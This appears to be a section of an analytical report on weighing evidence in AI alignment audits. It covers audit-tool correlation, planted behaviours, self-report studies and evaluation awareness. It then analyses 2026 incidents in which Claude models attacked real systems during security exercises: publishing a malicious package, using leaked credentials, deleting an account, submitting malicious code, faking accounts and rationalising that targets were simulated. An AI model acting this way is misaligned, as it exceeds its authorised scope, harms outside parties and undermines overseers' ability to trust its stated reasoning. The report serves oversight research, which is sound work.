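Average success rates only loosely limit how often two tools both succeed. Automated text completion succeeds 58.0% of the time and automated user sampling 53.2%. Both could succeed anywhere from 11.2% to 53.2% of the time, and if their successes were independent, the figure would be 30.9%.

Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the probability that both tools report the behaviour in a model without it. Suppose each tool gives a false alarm 10% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. If the tools were independent, both would give a false alarm 1% of the time, and the ratio for two positive reports would be about 31. Without independence, both could give a false alarm anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, and the ratio could be as low as 1.1, with no upper limit.

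The table needed would have the same form as the one for the two stool tests. It would show whether separate investigations with each tool reported a given behaviour in each model, with one column for models that have the behaviour and another for those that lack it.

Much of the first column could come from an appendix in which Sheshadri and colleagues chart every tool's success rate on every model. Separate runs on one model differ only by chance, so the rate at which two tools both succeed is the product of their success rates on each model, averaged over all 56 models. This is the same calculation as averaging squared risks over families in the Clark case. The result would hold only for this mix of models, since a different share of difficult ones would change the overlap.

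Even then, some of the agreement would come from the design of the experiment. Every configuration includes chat, so an investigator given another tool can find an obviously flattering model without using that tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text completion tool, the investigator never used it. Treating such a run as independent support for a chat-only investigation would be double counting.

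The same investigator also read the output of every tool, and some of the failures were the investigator's. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that grows more excited as a conversation goes on, Petri's summaries described the behaviour outright, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Several different investigators would have to read the same output to separate a tool's failures from an investigator's.

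*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives some idea of how much additional readers can add, though it studied flaws in AI benchmarks rather than the behaviour of models. Five models looked for 24 known flaws. The best model found 13 and the five combined found 20, with substantial overlap between their findings.

Different models can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of n auditors has a correlation of ρ, they are worth

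n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.3. The formula describes how precise an average of votes is, so it cannot replace the joint table in calculating a likelihood ratio.

### False alarms on clean models

AuditBench measures only how often an investigation finds a behaviour that is present. Its instructions state that the target has a planted behaviour and encourage the investigator to report close to the maximum of ten guesses. The investigator would presumably still list guesses for a model with no planted behaviour. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses, and a real auditor would not know which one was right.

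The existing runs could provide a partial check. For each behaviour, the 52 models with a different one can serve as controls, and the judge could count how often investigators wrongly attribute the behaviour to them. The controls would be imperfect, because the original Llama model may already have some of these habits. Steering towards honesty would probably do badly on this check, since the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have.

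The "introspection adapter" from Shenoy and colleagues is a small add-on, trained on hundreds of models with known behaviours, that makes a model describe what it has learned. On the first version of the AuditBench models, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. But it also invents behaviours for models that lack them, and Shenoy and colleagues provide one of the few figures for such false alarms.

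The adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers on the two sandbagging models that ten other methods had failed on, and in 15.8% of its answers on comparable AuditBench models that do not sandbag. As evidence of sandbagging, one such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Five such answers from one model can't be combined by multiplying their ratios to get 2.1⁵, or about 41, because an adapter that is wrong about a model once is likely to be wrong about it again.

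*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models from the start. A human working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Two benign models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because even if the true false-alarm rate were 78%, both would pass about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

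### Planted behaviours as a reference standard

A planted behaviour is a good reference standard only if the training worked. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 Llama models show their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model does. They also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Kane and colleagues filtered these by how clearly each showed its behaviour, using criteria fixed in advance, and tested their method on seven. This suited their purpose, but testing a tool only on clear cases overstates how well it works.

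Training also gave many of the AuditBench models a behaviour that nobody intended. Because of a fault in the data for the stronger concealment method, they continued past their own answers and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found the fault when they scanned 11,060 transcripts, then retrained the models and repeated their experiments. A defect like this could have affected every tool's results on those models at once.

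In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show that such side effects change what audit tools find. They tested a tool that translates activations into words on 19 models from an earlier collection, and it worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the source of that collection, states in its subtitle that such results strongly depend on the training method. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the studies that measured only how often the planted behaviour appears, but the revised version of AuditBench also reports that three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

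Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural problem could be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Kane and colleagues have some encouraging results. Their method picked out two behaviours that nobody had planted, one model's tendency to express distress and another's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had not.

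Most of the 14 behaviours are also habits rather than goals. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a model in which other researchers had planted 52 habits, all serving the hidden aim of scoring well with the system that grades its answers. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the aim.

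## Agreement between what models say and what they do

If a model says it would not give in to a user who disagrees with it, and then keeps to its answer in a test, an assessor might count two pieces of evidence that the model is steadfast, one from self-report and one from behaviour. The behaviour adds evidence only if a less steadfast model that had said the same thing would have been more likely to give in.

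Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of steadfast models and 60% of deferential ones say they would keep to their answers. The self-report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 90% of steadfast models and 30% of deferential ones do keep to their answers, regardless of what they said, the behaviour has a ratio of 3, and the two together have a ratio of 4.5. But if saying they would keep to their answers leads 90% of the deferential models that say so to do it, the behaviour adds no evidence and the combined ratio is only 1.5.

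### One session or two

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models behave as they say they will. The risk-taking test was a card game in which flipping more cards can win more or lose everything. In the test for sycophancy, the habit of giving in to users, each model judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged each one again after the user suggested the opposite answer. In the honesty test, it rated its confidence in its answers to factual questions twice. In the implicit bias test, it sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between social groups.

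The questionnaires asked about a specific policy for the task, such as using independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain. Each task had two policies, and the researchers repeated everything under 27 combinations of technical settings. They correlated how strongly a model endorsed a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means behaviour tends to go against the self-report.

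In one design, the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, so the model's answers were still in its input when it acted. In another, they were in separate sessions. Using the one-session data, the researchers also subtracted each model's endorsement of one policy from its endorsement of the other, did the same for its behaviour, and correlated the differences. Subtracting removes the effect of any general tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes.

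| Trait | One session | Separate sessions | Contrast between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | not meaningful |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.16 |

Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour was 0.40 when both were measured in the same session, about what similar studies find in people. For sycophancy, the agreement disappeared when they were measured in separate sessions. The models gave in on 55% of the dilemmas with no questionnaire beforehand, 43% after a questionnaire about deferring to the user, and almost none after one about independent judgement. Even a general personality questionnaire, which never mentions deferring, lowered the rate to 17%.

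Kocielnik and colleagues describe two confounds that can make a model's self-reports agree with its behaviour within a session. In behavioural priming, a question about a policy acts as a weak instruction to follow it. In self-report compliance, the model endorses whatever policy the prompt presents, so its answer reflects the prompt rather than a lasting trait. In both cases the prompt is a shared cause. A single questionnaire can lead a model that would normally give in to users to describe itself as independent and then act independently.

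Separate sessions keep the self-report from influencing the behaviour, much as blinding keeps a pathologist from being influenced by the suspect's presence. But evaluation awareness could still be a shared cause, because the questionnaires and the prompts for the card game and the dilemmas all told the models that they were taking part in a study.

### How much agreement survives

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that only honesty and implicit bias plausibly pass both checks (separate sessions and contrasts), and they call the result for honesty provisional. Even that seems generous, because the contrast reverses the sign for implicit bias and means little for honesty, whose two policies (calibrated confidence and stable confidence) are not opposites. Risk-taking does well on the contrast, but those data come from a single session, so they cannot rule out priming. The models flipped about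 19 cards after a questionnaire about seeking gains, compared with 8 after one about avoiding losses and 9 after none.

The result for honesty has two further weaknesses. The "behaviour" in this task consists of confidence ratings, which are a kind of self-report. The average of 0.53 comes mostly from three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the 11 had 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions, at about 0.65 each, while Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

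Most models sorted the words by stereotype whichever policy the questionnaire named. A model that sorts by stereotype every time will show a negative correlation if it endorses unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting. So the negative correlation for implicit bias does not have to mean that a stronger commitment to fairness makes a model more biased.

The study's confidence intervals also involve double counting. Each model contributed about 54 observations per task, but for every trait except risk-taking these fall into two clusters, one per policy, so they are closer to two pieces of evidence than to 54. In the one-session data for sycophancy, the correlation's interval runs from 0.39 to 0.53. When the researchers treated all of a model's observations as one cluster, the interval for a comparable estimate ran from 0.09 to 0.98.

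### Human raters and AI judges

Self-reports might fail to predict behaviour because the questionnaires ask about human traits that models do not have. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated the responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

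| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and AI judges | Humans and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were noisy, but Contreras calculates that a perfect self-report could still have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, or caution. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-reports matched neither. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded.

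Verbosity was the partial exception, though its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models' self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words they wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), models' self-reports matched AI judges' ratings much better than human ratings. If a single trait explained all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was 0.18. Self-reports and AI judges may share a bias. For example, similar training might teach models both to describe themselves as good assistants and to recognise the same style in others. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between self-reports and AI judges' ratings.

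Contreras calls this pattern suggestive but not established. With only 25 models, the shortfall from 0.31 to 0.18 could be chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, but it comes from a single test that wasn't corrected for the number of traits. With five traits, the probability of getting at least one result this strong by chance could be as high as 21%.

If AI judges share a bias with the self-reports they are used to check, the agreement between them is partly double counting. Human ratings of a sample of the same responses could reveal the shared bias, but adding more AI judges would not.

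### Self-descriptions that fit any model

A self-report can also match a model's behaviour without containing any information specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models predicted this rate for each academic subject, and the researchers compared the predictions with the measured rates.

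| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
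| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. A model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (0.27 against 0.25). Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, and little knowledge specific to themselves.

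An assessor's prior for a new model usually comes from how similar models behave. If the model's self-description mostly describes how AI assistants behave in general, an assessor who updates on it counts the same information twice.

The self-descriptions were also too favourable. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than that of AI agents in general. In the evaluation about abandoning correct answers, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

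### What self-reports can add

The same study contains some evidence in favour of self-reports. When models saw the exact items, their predictions about their own behaviour added a little to what other models' behaviour showed (a partial correlation of 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar caution that this may not be self-knowledge, because a model might read the items better than the average of other models does. They also cite several studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings.

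Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make a stronger case for one kind of self-report, a stated probability. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely a certain diagnosis was. In a separate session, they asked the models to choose an action for the same patients. If the stated probability contains everything the model uses, then among patients given the same stated probability, the model's choice should be independent of whether the patient is ill.

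The models did not fully meet this condition, because their choices contained some information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. These were stylised cases with known answers, which are easier to check than a model's account of its beliefs during a real incident. The more complete a model's stated probability is, the less its choice adds as evidence about the patient. If the two matched perfectly, they would count as one piece of evidence.

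Admissions of bad behaviour may deserve more weight than denials, because models tend to describe themselves favourably. Suppose 80% of models with some harmful habit deny it, as do 99% of models without it, and the rest admit to it. A denial is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a model without the habit as from one with it (0.99/0.80), while an admission is 20 times as likely from a model with the habit (0.20/0.01). These figures are invented, and the second ratio depends on false admissions being rare. They were not rare in AuditBench when models were steered towards honesty.

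### Six measures of evaluation awareness

Since agreement can come from a shared cause, measures that disagree might seem more valuable because they are at least not copies of one another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on 37 openly available models, using six measures related to evaluation awareness. The measures include how well each model can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, how well it can do so when test-like formatting no longer gives the answer away, and how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can separate the two.

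Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found a statistically significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at recognising tests in transcripts were less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). Recognising tests in transcripts had little correlation with the same ability when formatting was controlled (−0.18) or with the probe's accuracy (−0.11). They conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things, and that a single score for it is misleading.

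These measures are useful together only if each carries some evidence about awareness and they are conditionally independent. A lack of correlation is not enough, because the tosses of two coins are also uncorrelated but give no evidence about whether a model knows it is being tested. Yamin and colleagues make a similar point about their own condition, which a model could satisfy by stating random probabilities and taking random actions.

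Such measures would normally be correlated across models, as two sound tests for a disease are across patients. If half the models are aware, two tests that each detect 80% of aware models and falsely flag 10% of unaware ones, with independent errors, correlate at about 0.5. A correlation near zero therefore suggests that at least one measure is not tracking awareness, unless nearly all the models are aware or nearly all are unaware. If only 1% were aware, the same two tests would correlate at about 0.05.

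Noise could also explain the low correlations. Random error in two measures reduces the correlation between them according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other),

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.3, the observed correlation is only 0.24. With the 32 to 36 models in these comparisons, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so a strong relationship could easily go undetected.

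Noise is a possible explanation, because few models did well on the test that controls for formatting. Guessing would score 0.5, and eight of the ten models whose results Nayan and colleagues list scored between 0.46 and 0.55. Differences that small may be mostly chance, in which case we would not expect them to correlate with anything.

For one model, Gemma 2 9B, there is better evidence that the model's answers and a probe of its activations track different things. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the model's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained only on the original wording still separated tests from real use almost perfectly. The activations still contained information that the answers no longer reflected. However, a simpler probe of the same activations did little better than chance, so the internal evidence also depended on which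 probe the researchers used.

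## Several kinds of evidence on Anthropic's 2026 security incidents

The planted behaviours in AuditBench gave researchers a known answer to check their tools against. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and in July 2026 the company had to work out, without a known answer, what the models had believed and what they had been trying to do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

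- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of software for the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
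- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It searched for a replacement, broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise. A fault prevented this, and it broke into a third party's machine.

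### What the company first concluded

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents. It attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that the systems they found were part of the exercise. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

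A few days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a similar incident with Mythos 5 but was more cautious. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

In September Anthropic withdrew its confident claim about the models' beliefs because it had rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had mostly read the models' chains of thought. A model that sincerely thought it was in a simulation would say so, but so would a model that had talked itself into the idea because it wanted to finish the task. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the first explanation over the second, however often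 the model repeats it.

The July account also noted, with some caution, that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which might mean that more advanced models respond better. To check this, Anthropic later reran the research model from the point where it had stopped. It stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The chance that that model would eventually have stopped depends on how independent its decisions were. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 5.5% however long it ran. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

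### A second reading of the reasoning

Both accounts discuss one passage in Mythos 5's chain of thought. Early in the run, the model noticed that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet. It wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly sure the internet was simulated. The July account used this passage as evidence of a mistaken belief, and in September the company asked how well the evidence supported that belief.

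To find out, the researchers showed each output the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. This resembles the blind review that Green and colleagues recommend for suspicious deaths, since the copies judged each output without seeing the model's earlier decisions.

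Some of the gap could be reasonable, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and builders of such exercises often include realistic details. Realistic outputs are also not independent pieces of evidence for a real network, because a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. If one exercise in 1,000 used such a replica (an invented figure), the outputs' combined likelihood ratio could not exceed 1,000, a limit like the one in the blood-sample example. But a ratio near that limit would still turn prior odds of 100 to 1 for a simulation into 10 to 1 against it.

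Mythos 5 also never ran systematic tests to find out whether the network was real. In five places, it saw signs of a real network and wrote that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so Anthropic treats these remarks only as a possible sign of indifference.

### Interrupting the model with questions

The researchers next stopped the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. That share had fallen to 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400, although the evidence that the network was real had grown in the meantime.

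Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model withholds its concerns from people. But a promise of privacy might also prompt a model to produce a confession, much as some questionnaires in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues prompted the behaviour they asked about. The effect was modest, and sampling more answers would have added little certainty, because answers drawn from the same point in a transcript are highly correlated.

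When the model conceded some risk of harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It had no new information about the network when it revised the figure, only a need to justify itself, so the revision looks like a rationalisation.

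These answers conflict with the July account and often with one another. They do not show what the model believed, because its answers depended on how the question was worded. The model often answered a general question about what was going on differently from a direct question about the internet.

### Changing the evidence and watching the action

In the third method, which Anthropic calls resampling, the researchers edited the transcript at a chosen point and ran the model again from there. Unlike the first two methods, this one can distinguish between two explanations for the attacks. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have reduced the attacks. If the belief was mainly an excuse, the attacks should have continued.

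The table compares reruns of Mythos 5, started just before it committed to the PyPI plan, with reruns of Opus 4.7 from its own incident.

| Model | Added to the transcript | Reruns with action against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
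| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

(The figures for Opus 4.7 include harmless actions, such as reading public pages.)

Opus 4.7 had openly written that its target was real, and claimed to be authorised to attack it. The reruns fit that account. More proof that the company was real made no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised mostly stopped it. The model's belief that it was authorised did affect what it did, even though the belief was poorly founded. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

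The signs of a real network changed Mythos 5's reasoning much more than its behaviour. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. With that remark in 88% of reruns and the action in 45%, at least 33% must have contained both (88 + 45 − 100), so doubt about the simulation did not stop the model in those reruns.

The test works only if the edits changed the model's belief, and a second measurement makes this less certain. The researchers pooled these reruns with others from a slightly earlier point and asked the model about real-world impact. The share of answers acknowledging it rose only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping error bars. If the belief barely changed, there was little reason to expect the model's behaviour to change. The remark that a target might be real may also have been a passing hedge.

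The belief had some influence, because the plain statement always stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. In 22% of reruns, though, the model looked for a simulated registry instead. The results therefore fit better with a model that keeps attacking until it is certain of doing harm than with one that does not care whether its targets are real.

A partly different explanation is that Mythos 5 may have continued because it was already on that course. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a course of action gathers momentum and that this also biases how the model interprets new evidence. The reruns cannot fully separate momentum from the model's own tendencies, because each begins with a long record of earlier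 misbehaviour.

Most of this work shares a source of error, because other language models classified the reasoning, the answers and the actions. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages. If a classifier makes the same mistakes with and without the added evidence, a difference between the two conditions is still informative.

### Faint signs in the activations

Two tools examined the activations of Mythos 5. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When the model described its environment as simulated, words such as "perhaps" and "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched passages. The ratio is only about 1.4, and neighbouring positions share much of their content, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for every position would greatly overstate the evidence.

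The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. The model called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that something was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. This is evidence of hidden doubt only if the tool produces such descriptions less often when a model sincerely and correctly believes that it is in a simulation.

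The same tool found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe an answer that argues for continuing. The company also knows that the tool can invent things, and calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive. This evidence suggests the same thing as the follow-up answers, but the two are not independent, because the activations come from the model as it processes the same transcript and writes the same sentences.

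### Several judgements from one text

In July, Anthropic's staff read Mythos 5's reasoning and attributed the attack to an honest mistake. In a later test, an automated monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in transcripts mostly accepted the model's explanation and would probably have missed the incident. The monitor's agreement with the staff would have added almost no evidence, because both relied on the model's stated belief.

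When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor raised the alarm far more often. This second judgement was useful because it could differ from the model's explanation. But reasoning sometimes helps a monitor. The same system would have caught the internal research model, mainly because that model's reasoning described the harm it had done.

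Follow-up answers also pass through the text, since a model that resumes from a transcript reads all of its own earlier explanations before it replies. One detail shows how much this may matter. During long runs, software replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary. After the second such replacement, Mythos 5's acknowledgements of possible harm jumped from near zero to about 40%, though nothing about the network had changed. (The first replacement had no such effect.)

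Anthropic nevertheless trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a reason to weigh each of them carefully, but it doesn't justify counting them as two separate pieces of evidence.

### The same model in a different incident

AISI's incident is a check that does not depend on the same transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

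Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran that episode with additions to the summary of the model's earlier work that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16, it still went on with the attack in every rerun. It also did so in 3 of 25 reruns that included a section explicitly forbidding the attack.

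This gives better evidence than the company's own reruns did that the stated belief did not control the behaviour, because the additions clearly changed the answers. However, the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same episode, so a model that answered correctly when asked may never have considered the question while it was working. The share of attacking runs that contained any reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

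Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any human user of AI coding tools might have. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Poor reasoning alone should produce mistakes in both directions, so this pattern suggests that the goal of continuing influenced the reasoning. Mythos 5 also made more such arguments than less capable models from the same company did.

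Agreement between AISI and Anthropic is stronger evidence than agreement between a reader and a monitor of the same transcript. But the two groups shared findings throughout, studied the same model and simulated the network with related versions of the Petri software. Any flaw in that kind of simulation could affect both results. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied heavily on text from the models they were investigating.

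### Replications that models can see through

Both groups also built new exercises, with a simulated internet, to see how often models would misbehave when they were not continuing from a record of earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone's system, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

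| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has the worst results in both sets, and this finding is fairly robust. The rates are not robust, since they differ between the sets by a factor of 30 or more for the two newest models. This is partly because AISI counted a narrower outcome and partly because the exercises differed. Anthropic's automated auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises its figures.

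In every harmful run from Anthropic, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and only the people or accounts in the rest. Here the models were right, since everything was simulated. A sincere belief and a convenient excuse would again produce the same text, and there is no real victim to show that the belief is false.

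Evaluation awareness distorts the figures in the other direction. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of AISI's runs, but the newer Anthropic models, which misbehaved far less, mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote this while attacking real people.

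### Recklessness and the question of hidden goals

None of the company's pre-release audits had indicated misconduct this severe. The audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Repeating them would not have helped, because each repetition would have left out the same kind of exercise.

The audits also gave little guidance on a training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Staff also found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8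 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The September assessment attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The models' behaviour supports this better than their statements do. The early Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit. The internal research model abandoned the exercise in every rerun that started soon after its target had gone down and that gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty. A model that wanted to break into systems for its own purposes would have had little reason to leave.

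There is no such test for Mythos 5 itself, the most worrying of the four. It kept to its task throughout and did not hide its traces, but its greater openness in supposedly private answers is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Järviniemi and colleagues also think that it was probably driven by completing the task, though they call this difficult to analyse. Finishing the exercise is itself a goal in the sense used here, and the reruns in which the model looked for another registry after losing the first are evidence of it.

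METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to review the four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks from September and can be extended. AISI is also giving METR its own transcripts. No findings from either review appear to be public yet, so the only detailed assessments come from Anthropic and a group that worked closely with it.

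Some outside criticism is more about supervision than about what the model believed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in August that people had lumped together incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had different causes. He said the common factor was that nobody had been monitoring the tests. Live monitoring could have ended the Mythos 5 run whatever the model believed, provided that the monitor did not rely on the model's own account.

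## Published attempts to combine evidence about AI systems

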